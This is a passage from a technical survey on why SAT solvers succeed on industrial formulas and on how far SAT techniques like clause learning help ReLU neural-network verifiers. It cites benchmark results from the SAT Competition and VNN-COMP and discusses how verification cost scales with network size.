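| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Community structure | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Best mix of five features (differs by column) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

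On the industrial formulas, none of these parameters explains more than 14% of the variation, and the best combination leaves 71% unexplained. The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear, since all those formulas come from one source and their size alone explains 84%. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because many parameters are harder to compute than the formula is to solve, and backdoors with restarts were available for only 420 of the 1,238 industrial formulas.

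### Community structure

A formula has good community structure if its variables fall into groups such that most clauses stay within one group. The usual measure is modularity, Q. Each group's score is the share of the graph's edge weight inside it minus the share expected if the edges were random. Q is the highest total score that any grouping achieves, and it is always below 1. In the sample Zulkoski and colleagues studied, Q averaged 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

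Mull and colleagues gave a short proof that modularity cannot by itself explain why solvers succeed. It had seemed a good candidate for the hidden structure that solvers exploit, because it separates industrial formulas from random ones very well and earlier studies had found that it correlates moderately with solving time.

Start with any formula and add a new variable x. For every pair of old variables y and z, add the clause (x or y or z). Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. Every two variables now share a clause, which makes the graph a single dense cluster. Then make c copies of the formula, each with its own variables. The copies have no connection to each other, and each contains 1/c of the total edge weight, so

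Q ≥ c × (1/c − 1/c²) = 1 − 1/c.

Twenty copies of a formula, each with its own variables, form a larger formula with a modularity of at least 0.95. The larger formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a fast algorithm for highly modular formulas would also solve any SAT problem quickly. Mull and colleagues extend the argument to a broad class of similar measures.

Because one could object that industrial formulas aren't built this way, Mull and colleagues also studied a random model that other researchers had proposed as a realistic imitation of them. The model divides n variables into c equal communities. Each clause's variables come from a single community with probability p and from several communities otherwise. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. They proved that, when c is below roughly n^(1/10), unsatisfiable formulas from this model need exponentially long resolution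 proofs with high probability.

That condition is restrictive because n^(1/10) is only about 4 for a million variables, and an industrial formula may have many more communities. Mull and colleagues offer only experiments for larger numbers of communities. Still, with 4 communities and p = 0.95, the modularity is at least 0.7 on average, which is close to the industrial figure, and the theorem applies to such formulas once they are large enough. The grouping of variables into communities therefore does not explain why industrial formulas are easy.

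### Mergeability and proofdoors

Mergeability concerns the proof more than the graph. Resolving two clauses with three literals each normally gives a clause with four. In the worked example, however, resolving (not A or not C or not D) with (not A or not C or D) gave a clause with only two, because the clauses shared two literals. Frequent merges like this keep learned clauses short, and short clauses rule out more assignments. Researchers have proved results about proof systems based on merges, but Singh and colleagues consider it unclear whether industrial formulas consistently merge well, and they find little evidence linking merge counts to solving time.

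Their own proposal is the proofdoor, which describes an unsatisfiable formula that a solver can refute one piece at a time. The clauses fall into a sequence of chunks. After each chunk, the solver needs to remember only a summary, called an interpolant, which is a set of clauses over the variables that later chunks also use. Four numbers describe a proofdoor:

- c, the largest number of clauses in any interpolant
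- w, the largest pathwidth of any chunk (like treewidth, but measuring closeness to a path)
- s, the number of clauses from the previous interpolant that each new clause depends on
- k, the number of chunks

Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution proof whose size is of order n × 3^(w+s) × k × c, where n is the number of variables. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and c and k grow no faster than n, the size of the proof is polynomial in n.

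They apply this to a check that a floating-point adder gives the same result for a + b as for b + a. The formula describes two copies of the circuit with the inputs swapped and requires some output bit to differ, so it is unsatisfiable if the adder is correct. The chunks follow the stages of addition: comparing the exponents, aligning the numbers, adding them, normalising and rounding. Each interpolant is little more than a list of wires that carry equal values in both copies, and each new equality depends on only a few earlier ones. So w and s stay constant and the proof is short, although the formula as a whole has a large pathwidth and its treewidth alone would not predict a short proof.

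The result depends on where the formula is cut. A formula that checks whether xy = yx also has a short proof, but if a cut separates one whole multiplier from the rest, the interpolant must distinguish correct products from incorrect ones. For n-bit numbers, such an interpolant needs at least 2ⁿ clauses, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits. Deciding whether a formula with a given partition meets given limits is NP-hard.

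The theorem also assumes an idealised solver that always makes the best possible guess, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers guess by heuristics and delete clauses to save memory. The support for proofdoors comes from proofs about particular arithmetic circuits, not from a comparison with solving times on a broad set of formulas.

### The 2026 competition

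*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind the solver Mallob, gives the winning results in three tracks of the SAT Competition.

| Track | Winner | Cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

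The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* specified 300 to 600 formulas for the main track, so the winner solved between 46% and 92% of them. If there were 400 formulas, as in each of the three previous years, the winner solved 69%. Solvers in this track must supply a certificate for every answer, including "unsatisfiable", so each answer can be checked.

More hardware helped surprisingly little. The cloud entry could use 160,000 core-seconds per formula, 32 times the main track's limit, but it solved only 9% more formulas than the main-track winner. It solved one more formula than the parallel entry, with five times the budget. These comparisons are rough because parallel search wastes some effort, but they suggest that many of the unsolved formulas are far beyond current solvers.

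Results from earlier competitions are similar. *SAT-ACT* (2026) tested the solver CaDiCaL on all 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025, with and without a neural network to guide its guesses. Both versions failed to solve the same 411 formulas (34%). The guided version solved 21 formulas that the ordinary version did not, but failed on 16 that the ordinary version solved, for a net gain of five.

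These failure rates do not apply to industrial formulas in general, because the SAT Competition selects for difficulty. Each main-track team must submit 20 new formulas, and at least half must be ones that MiniSat cannot solve in a minute but the team's own solver can solve in an hour. Many formulas that companies solve every day would be too easy to count toward that half.

### How much of the success theory explains

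When a pure CDCL solver refutes a formula quickly, its run produces a short resolution proof. This does not explain why so many industrial formulas have short proofs or how the solver finds them.

Researchers have explained why short proofs exist for some arithmetic circuits. Engineers build an adder in stages, for example, and the proof can follow those stages. Other designed systems plausibly have short proofs for similar reasons, but nobody has shown this for the wide range of formulas that solvers handle. A complete explanation may not exist, since Singh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a family of formulas has polynomial-size proofs.

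How solvers find short proofs in practice is mostly unexplained. Finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists, and the theorems about CDCL avoid this difficulty by assuming that the solver guesses perfectly. Real solvers guess imperfectly and often succeed anyway. Two decades of benchmarks show this, but we have no theory for predicting which new kinds of problem will be easy.

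## Whether the SAT experience carries over to ReLU networks

SAT techniques help when built into ReLU verifiers, but they help a slow solver much more than the fastest one. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, July 2026) reports the latest test. Its technique raised the number of queries proved safe by 19% in Marabou, which runs on CPUs, and by 2% in α,β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs.

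### Where the two problems differ

An activation pattern assigns on or off to every neuron, just as a SAT assignment gives true or false to every variable. A verifier can therefore guess neuron states, propagate the consequences and learn clauses, as a SAT solver does, but the two problems are otherwise mostly different.

| Point of comparison | Industrial SAT formula | ReLU query | Basis for the ReLU column |
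|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses at the start | Up to millions | None that restrict anything | Follows from the encoding |
| One propagation step | Look up the clauses that contain one variable | Recompute bounds through the network, often taking milliseconds | Measured |
| Variables per constraint | Two or three for a simple logic gate | 5 or 50 in an ACAS Xu network | Counted |
| Source of structure | Engineers' designs | Training | Argued |
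| Main source of pruning | Learned clauses | Numerical bounds | Partly measured |

The most important difference may be that a ReLU verifier starts without clauses that constrain its variables. NeuralSAT, the main verifier built around clause learning, begins with clauses such as (v or not v), which are true whatever v is. An industrial SAT formula already contains clauses that relate its variables, so one guess can force a long chain of other values. A verifier has to find each such constraint by arithmetic.

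That arithmetic is slow. Davis and Wu's average times and search sizes imply roughly 2 milliseconds per subproblem for α,β-CROWN on small image classifiers and 0.8 seconds for Marabou on networks that classify handwritten digits. Very small networks take far less. Because subproblems are slow, each one that a learned clause rules out saves more time than it would in SAT, and checking the clauses takes almost no time by comparison. But the slowness also limits how many subproblems a solver can get through, and a search with only a few thousand produces at most a few thousand conflicts to learn from.

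In an ACAS Xu network, every neuron after the first hidden layer sums 50 inputs. Fixing the state of one neuron that supplies them will often leave the sum free to be positive or negative. In a three-literal SAT clause, by contrast, the third literal must be true once the other two are false. This suggests that neurons force each other's states less often than SAT variables do. Convolutional networks may behave differently because each neuron takes input from only a small patch.

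The argument about structure is the least certain. Short proofs about an adder can follow the stages its engineers designed, whereas nobody assigns a role to each neuron in a trained network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) nevertheless claims that clauses in network verification share important characteristics with those in industrial SAT benchmarks. But a ReLU query starts with no useful clauses, so the form of these clauses partly reflects the solver that generated them.

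### Clause learning over neurons

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced NeuralSAT in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It combines clause learning with the same family of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. Their example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

p = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The output is y = −p + q − 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 0. NeuralSAT proves it as follows.

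1. The first bounds give y ≤ 1, which is inconclusive. The solver guesses that q is off.
2. With q off, y = −p − 1, which is at most −1. No counterexample exists here, so the solver learns the clause (q is on) and undoes its guess.
3. The clause forces q to be on, so x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at least 0, and the sum inside p is at least 0.5. So p must be on too. Here a numerical bound has done the work that a clause does in SAT.
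4. With both neurons on, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. No guesses remain to undo, so the answer is "safe".

Ordinary branch and bound would examine the same two cases, so the learned clause saves nothing. The same can happen in a large search. Suppose a solver shows that no counterexample has A on, B off and C on, and learns a clause excluding that combination. Every other case in the same search tree differs in the state of at least one of these neurons, because its path branched off at one of them, so the clause cannot rule out any of those cases. To benefit from the clause, the solver must shorten it, restart with a different order of splits, or move on to another query.

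*PICID* (2025) describes a way to shorten clauses in Marabou. When the solver refutes a case, it analyses the proof, and the clause keeps only the splits that the proof used. If the proof did not use B's state, the clause becomes "A and C are not both on", which also applies where B is on.

α,β-CROWN learns from refuted cases as well, through the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). For the same three neurons, the full conflict becomes the inequality a + c − b ≤ 1, where each letter is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The solver's relaxation allows fractions in between, so this inequality can tighten a bound even before the solver has split on A, B or C. The fastest bound-propagation solver therefore already uses a numerical form of conflict learning.

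Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 60 safe queries about image classifiers, after removing queries that α,β-CROWN and another solver, MN-BaB, could settle within 20 seconds. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, the full version proved 58 safe, and a version without restarts proved 38.

Both versions learned clauses, so the 53% gain measures what restarts add to clause learning, not what clause learning adds to bounding. Duong and colleagues expect little benefit from restarts without learned clauses, arguing that they would only change the order of the splits. They may be right, but order can matter a great deal, as Swisa and Katz found on the aircraft networks. The median number of splits in NeuralSAT fell by only 9%, so much of the gain probably came from a minority of queries on which the first order was bad. Testing a version with restarts but no learned clauses would have separated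 the two effects.

The learned clauses were short, averaging 16 literals on the largest network, which had 62,464 neurons. Duong and colleagues note that a clause of that length can block 2^62,448 activation patterns. That is only about one in every 65,536 patterns, whereas fixing a single neuron rules out half of them. Many of the blocked patterns may already be impossible for the allowed inputs.

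Across five benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 queries safe, while α,β-CROWN, which did no clause learning at the time, proved 452. NeuralSAT found slightly more counterexamples, 136 to 133. The comparison is a little unfair to NeuralSAT because the α,β-CROWN team had tuned about ten settings per benchmark and the NeuralSAT team had tuned none. NeuralSAT did far better than Marabou, which proved at most 173 queries safe, but clause learning may not be the reason, because Marabou could not run on the larger networks.

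### Reusing conflicts from earlier queries

Engineers often ask many similar questions about one network. To find the largest safe change to an image, for example, a program might try a radius of 0.05, then 0.03, then 0.04. If no input within 0.05 is a counterexample with neurons A and B both on, then no input within 0.03 is either, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. In general, a conflict like this stays valid whenever the new query's allowed inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the old query's.

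Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues used this fact in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (March 2026). They added a store of conflicts to Marabou and used a SAT solver to check each new subproblem against it. The table compares this version with ordinary Marabou on three kinds of task. A conflict "takes effect" when it rules out a subproblem or forces a neuron's state.

| Task | Result without reuse | Result with reuse | Conflicts recorded per task | Effects per task |
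|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest safe radius around a digit image | 160 of 1,000 solved, 315.6 seconds on average | 185 solved, 233.5 seconds | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Check a spacecraft docking certificate by splitting the inputs | 489 of 491 solved, 84.1 seconds | 491 solved, 43.9 seconds | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Find a minimal set of pixels that fixes a traffic sign's label | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

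Recorded conflicts rarely took effect, about once for every 13 conflicts in the first task and once for every 40 in the third. Yet in the second, the time nearly halved with fewer than two effects per task, presumably because each one avoided a large amount of search.

These speed-ups apply only when earlier queries have produced conflicts that later ones can reuse. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 of the 680 docking queries because Marabou had solved them without splitting the inputs. In the traffic-sign task, only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts.

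### Lookahead lemmas

SAT solvers also pause the search periodically to look for useful new facts, which is called inprocessing. Davis and Wu applied this to ReLU verifiers. Before the search starts, their method fixes each unstable neuron as on and then as off, and computes quick bounds for each choice. If the bounds rule out a counterexample for one choice, the neuron must be in the other state. If a choice forces a second neuron into one state, the solver records the implication.

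In NeuralSAT's example, fixing q as off rules out a counterexample, so q must be on. Fixing q as on forces p to be on, so these two probes leave only one activation pattern to check. In a real network, the verifier passes such facts to a SAT solver, which combines them to discard subproblems and shorten learned clauses.

| Solver | Benchmark | Proved safe before | Proved safe after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
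|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST digits | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou | safeNLP | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR images, three networks | 274 | 279 | 62 | 57 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

Part of the gap between the solvers may come from the benchmarks, since Davis and Wu tested them on different ones. Even so, the ACAS Xu results suggest that good bounding helps more than lookahead. Marabou with lookahead left 15 of 163 queries unanswered after 20 minutes each on four processor cores. The best solvers at VNN-COMP 2025 left none unanswered with under two minutes per query, though they ran on more powerful machines.

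With α,β-CROWN on one CIFAR network, lookahead reduced the average number of subproblems by 71% but the average time by only 10%. A GPU processes subproblems in large batches, so removing most of a batch may save little time. With lookahead, Marabou also found slightly fewer counterexamples on safeNLP (575, down from 596), which Davis and Wu attribute to the changed search order.

### How much learning adds to bounding

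Elsaleh and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using the same solver and bounds with and without learned conflicts. Learned conflicts made the solver 1.35 to 1.92 times faster, but this was for series of related queries on a CPU solver. For single queries on α,β-CROWN, the leading GPU solver, the closest figure is Davis and Wu's 2%. That figure probably understates the total benefit of learning, because it measures only what lookahead adds to the inequalities α,β-CROWN already learns.

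These results are consistent with the trend that Kaulen and colleagues observed at VNN-COMP 2025, where tools were converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. NeuralSAT combines this design with clause learning, but that has not given it a lead. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the top eight tools in 2026 all ran on the machine with a GPU, including PyRAT, which had used a CPU-only machine the year before.

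Clause learning was the advance that made large SAT formulas practical to solve, whereas most of the progress in ReLU verification has come from bounds that are tighter and faster to compute, with learning as a useful addition. The history of SAT solvers therefore gives little reason to expect learning to improve ReLU verification as much.

### SAT formulas written as networks

One VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests verifiers on SAT problems. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, mainly to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable.

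Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer. For v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs between 0 and 1 and c + 2v ReLUs, which is at most 700 for these formulas. The first of its two outputs reaches 1 when every clause is true. The second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it must be a satisfying assignment.

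| Solver (2025) | Counterexamples found, of 50 | Proved safe, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 9 |
| nnenum | 35 | 9 |
| NNV | 16 | 2 |

A solver that relaxes each neuron separately cannot prove any of the 50 safe queries without splitting. The second output is zero when all inputs are 0 and when all are 1. A convex relaxation that contains both points must also contain their midpoint, where every input is 1/2 and the second output is still zero. Every clause also looks true at that point, as in the first reduction from 3-SAT. The relaxation therefore always allows a false counterexample, and the solver has to search. One hundred variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, so the three successful solvers must have pruned heavily on the largest formulas.

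Their perfect scores still don't show that the hardness doesn't matter in practice, because the formulas are small. Most SAT solvers need only about a second for a random formula with 200 variables, so a benchmark that stops at 100 may be too small to reveal exponential growth. But the results of PyRAT and nnenum show that even the benchmark's small formulas can be too hard for a respectable verifier.

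The scores also don't show that verifiers match SAT solvers, which are remarkably fast on large industrial formulas but not on random ones. A fair test would give the original formulas to a SAT solver and the networks to a verifier, then compare how their running times grow as variables are added.

It is also unclear which technique accounts for the solvers' success. NeuralSAT learns clauses, but CORA did just as well using splitting and geometric bounds. α,β-CROWN can pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, so some of its success here may come from integer programming.

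### The same function in a harder form

Li and Nguyen took the opposite approach in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, so the correct answer to every query stays the same.

In their example, x₁ is between 1 and 4 and x₂ is between 1 and 2. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1). The sum is always between 3 and 7, so the neuron is stable. Relusplitter replaces it with three neurons, where w stands for x₁ + x₂ − 3.5:

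a = max(0, w), b = max(0, −w), and m = max(0, a − b + 4.5).

Since max(0, w) − max(0, −w) equals w, m is the same as before. But w ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so a and b are both unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, so the upper limit on the number of cases rises from 4 to 16.

The rewriting also loosens the bounds. When w is 0, the true value of m is 4.5. A solver that relaxes a and b separately lets each range from 0 to about 0.94, so it lets m range from about 3.6 to 5.4. The first toy network had the same difficulty.

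On a benchmark of digit classifiers, Li and Nguyen found that the rewriting made solvers more than five times slower on average. On two benchmarks of larger image networks, some queries that had taken under two minutes remained unsolved after 20 minutes once rewritten. The VNN-COMP 2025 version mixed original and rewritten queries and allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN answered 78% of all the queries, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%.

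So how easy a query is to solve depends partly on how the network is written, not only on the function it computes. A mechanical rewriting can hide some of whatever structure verifiers exploit in trained networks. This strengthens the case for caution when an auditor receives a finished network, because a developer who wanted to obstruct the audit could run the rewriting tool without retraining or training data.

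The result is less worrying for cooperative developers, since there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such pairs of neurons. A verifier could also be designed to detect them. One lookahead probe would show that b must be off whenever a is on, but Davis and Wu did not test their method on Relusplitter's networks.

### What would show a real analogue of industrial structure

The most direct evidence would come from comparing trained networks with artificial controls. Researchers could pair each trained network with one that has the same shape, the same number of unstable neurons and a similar margin between the true minimum and the threshold, but shuffled or random weights. If solvers needed far fewer subproblems on the trained networks, training would be producing hidden structure that these measures don't capture. If solvers needed about as many on both, small numbers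 of unstable neurons and wide margins would be enough to explain their success.

Researchers would then have to identify that structure. One candidate is a small set of neurons whose states, once fixed in any combination, let the solver settle the rest of the problem from its bounds. This would be the counterpart of a strong backdoor in SAT. Another candidate resembles a proofdoor. The layers are the natural chunks of a network, and the summary after each layer would be a short list of inequalities about its outputs. Bound propagation finds such a proof, with two inequalities per neuron, when it proves a property without splitting. Nobody knows how many more inequalities the harder queries would need.

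Any proposed measure should predict solving times on networks that were not used to choose it, and do so better than size and the number of unstable neurons alone. It should also withstand the kind of objection that defeated modularity in SAT. Queries with known answers would help test such a measure. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* generates networks that are robust by construction, and has exposed a bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers. Because these networks are not trained, they can be used to test a proposed explanation but not to establish that it holds in practice.

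To test the effect of clause learning, researchers should run one solver with every combination of learning and restarts turned on or off, using the same bounds and the same GPU. They should record the length of each learned clause and how often it rules out a subproblem. If a network has structure like that of industrial formulas, short clauses learned in one part of the search should keep ruling out subproblems in other parts.

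## How solving cost changes as networks grow

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered every query about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but only 61.5% of the queries about two vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. No one appears to have measured how solvers' running time grows with network size on a fixed set of queries.

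### What one bounding pass costs

The time to prove a query safe is roughly the time to bound one subproblem multiplied by the number of subproblems, which depends on how loose the bounds are. A larger network can make each subproblem slower to bound, loosen the bounds and increase the number of subproblems, but these three effects grow at very different rates.

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, and linear bounds take more. To bound every neuron in a network with L layers of n neurons, a solver carries an n-by-n matrix of coefficients back from each layer to the input, which takes about L²n³/2 multiplications. Running the network once takes about Ln². With eight layers of 4,096 neurons, computing all the linear bounds therefore takes about as many multiplications as running the network 16,000 times.

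Bounding takes a lot of computation, but the time it takes grows polynomially with network size. Doubling the width multiplies the time by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. GPUs do this kind of arithmetic well, so if verification required only bounding, handling large networks would mostly require more hardware.

### How bounds loosen with depth

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives a small example of how interval bounds widen. A layer takes two values, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and outputs their sum and difference. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. If a second layer adds those outputs, the result is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, for the same reason as in the first toy network.

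Stacking more of these layers makes the error grow exponentially. (The biases are large enough to keep every neuron on, so the ReLUs play no part, and the ranges are measured from each value's midpoint.)

| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±2 | ±4 |
| 4 | ±4 | ±16 |
| 10 | ±32 | ±1,024 |
| 20 | ±1,024 | ±1,048,576 |

Loose bounds also make the solver treat some neurons as unstable when tighter bounds would prove them stable. Suppose a neuron in the tenth layer receives a sum that always lies between 1 and 65, so the neuron is always on. If interval arithmetic puts the sum between −991 and 1,057, the solver has to allow for the neuron being off as well.

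Linear bounds are exact in this example because they lose accuracy only at unstable ReLUs. When a neuron's sum ranges from −1 to 1, the straight line that bounds its output from above is too high by 0.5 at zero. For a range of −10 to 10, it is too high by 5. Wider ranges in one layer therefore cause larger errors in the next, and these errors can build up even with the better method.

The same paper measured the effect on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer by using interval arithmetic instead of linear bounds for some hidden neurons. With two layers, the final bounds did not change because no hidden neuron needed interval arithmetic. With four layers, the bounds were off by about 4 to 6, and with six layers by about 750 to 790. An error as large as the six-layer one would probably exceed any margin between two class scores.

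*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) found a similar problem with zonotopes, which are sets that keep track of some of the relations between neurons. Its networks predicted the state of a system of tanks one time step ahead and were applied repeatedly. For a network with eight layers, the zonotope bounds diverged. The paper also proposed networks with a special form that allows tight bounds to be computed with little computation, and the bounds for these networks stayed close to the range seen in samples. Training can therefore limit how much accuracy the bounds lose with depth, but only when the form of the network can be chosen freely.

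### From 20 unstable neurons to 2,000

A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k cases to check, or 1,048,576 when k is 20. At the highest speed that Zhou and colleagues reached, a solver would check all of these in under a second, but 40 unstable neurons would take about ten days. With 2,000, the limit is about 10^602 cases, too many for any hardware to enumerate.

Each neuron that a tighter bound shows to be stable halves the number of cases a solver must check in the worst case. If tighter bounds showed a tenth of the 2,000 neurons to be stable, the number of cases would fall by a factor of about 10^60, but about 10^542 would remain.

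Solvers rarely need to enumerate all the cases, so solving time in practice depends mainly on how many splits it takes to make the error in the bounds smaller than the property's margin. If a depth of about 20 splits were enough for a network of any size, solving time would grow only as fast as the time for one bounding pass. If the necessary depth grew in proportion to the number of neurons, solving time would grow exponentially. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for trained networks.

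### VGG16 and the vision transformers

The table shows the share of queries that α,β-CROWN answered in two successive competitions. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Answered, 2025 | Answered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
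| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

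The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Each query tests whether changing certain pixels in a photograph, from a single pixel to the whole image, can change the network's label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 17 queries safe and found a counterexample for the other, and in 2026 it proved all 18 safe. The queries probably differed between the two years, because the benchmark picks its images and pixels at random. Three other solvers proved 15 or 16 of the 2026 queries safe.

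The one-pixel queries are much easier than the size of the network suggests. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, but each takes input from only a three-by-three patch of pixels. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of them (nine positions times 64 filters). The others keep fixed values, so they cannot be unstable. The effect spreads in later layers.

The whole-image queries are more impressive, but how impressive depends on how far each pixel may move, which the benchmark's description doesn't give. A small enough change leaves few neurons unstable even when it affects every pixel. The sample is also small. Even if the 18 queries were drawn at random from a larger population, success on all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

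Most of VGG16's parameters also have little to do with the number of cases. One layer connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons, so it contains about 103 million of the 138 million parameters. Those weights slow a bounding pass and use more memory, but the layer adds at most 4,096 unstable neurons.

The vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. Their verification queries allow every value in a small colour image to change by up to 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. A solver has to relax the attention layers as well as the ReLUs.

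The proposers removed the transformer queries that a simple bound or attack could settle, so the comparison with VGG16 is not quite fair. CIFAR-100 is a better match, since the same team filtered its queries in a similar way and set the same time limit. Of the queries without a known counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved 76% safe on CIFAR-100 in 2026 and 61.5% on the transformers, although the CIFAR-100 networks have at least 30 times as many parameters. Training the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN bounds may explain part of this gap.

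Another solver, ACT, answered "safe" on all 200 transformer queries in 2026. This is weak evidence that it solved them, because the filter had left almost no easily found counterexamples that could prove an answer wrong. ACT answered only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong.

Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry, also suggest that parameter count matters little. SuperSimple runs an attack, computes linear bounds and never splits. On MalBeWare it proved 120 queries safe, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, whose networks are at least seven times smaller, it proved only 54 of the 139 safe queries. Most safe queries on the smaller networks therefore needed splitting, but hardly any on the larger ones did.

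### Spreading one network over two GPUs

If a network doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, a verifier can't compute bounds for it on that GPU, regardless of the number of cases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, from June 2026, adapts two methods used to train large models to get around this limit. All its experiments used two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the tables of coefficients between the GPUs. The largest test used a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has more than a billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. The experiment computed bounds for robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each input, but did not search for a complete answer. In deeper networks, tensor parallelism loosens the bounds because it uses interval arithmetic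 for some hidden neurons to avoid extra communication. This substitution caused the errors of several hundred in six-layer networks.

Fully sharded data parallelism stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only when a layer needs it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to those from one GPU. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

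This second method also works with branch and bound, but it saved almost no memory there. α,β-CROWN tunes a separate slope for each unstable neuron in each subproblem, and these slopes take far more memory than the weights. For one digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Over ten rounds of search covering 49,888 subproblems, each of the two GPUs used slightly more memory than a single GPU had used on its own.

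The largest network with a complete answer was the bigger CIFAR-100 network, which has about 95 MB of weights. The solver proved that query safe from its first bounds, without splitting. The runs with splitting stopped after five or ten rounds because they were meant to compare memory use. The work reduces the memory needed for a bounding pass, but it doesn't tighten the bounds or reduce the number of subproblems. Using more GPUs, an option listed as future work, could process more subproblems at once, but extra speed helps little when the number of subproblems grows exponentially.

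### Whether the record can be extrapolated

The optimistic argument starts from how quickly solvers are improving. On CIFAR-100, the share of queries that α,β-CROWN answered rose from 64.5% to 80.0% in one year on the same type of machine. On ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, it rose from 91.3% to 98.6%. Good solvers have also become easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, took two months to write with the AI tool Claude Code. Since every stabilised neuron halves the worst case, better bounds could also offset a good deal of growth in network size.

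These gains are evidence of progress, but some may be smaller than they look. NeuralSAT's share on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 56.0% to 68.5%, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. Unless that listing is out of date, much of the rise probably came from drawing easier queries. If NeuralSAT's rise is a fair measure of that effect, α,β-CROWN's true gain was closer to 3 percentage points than to 15. On the vision transformers, both solvers did slightly worse than the year before.

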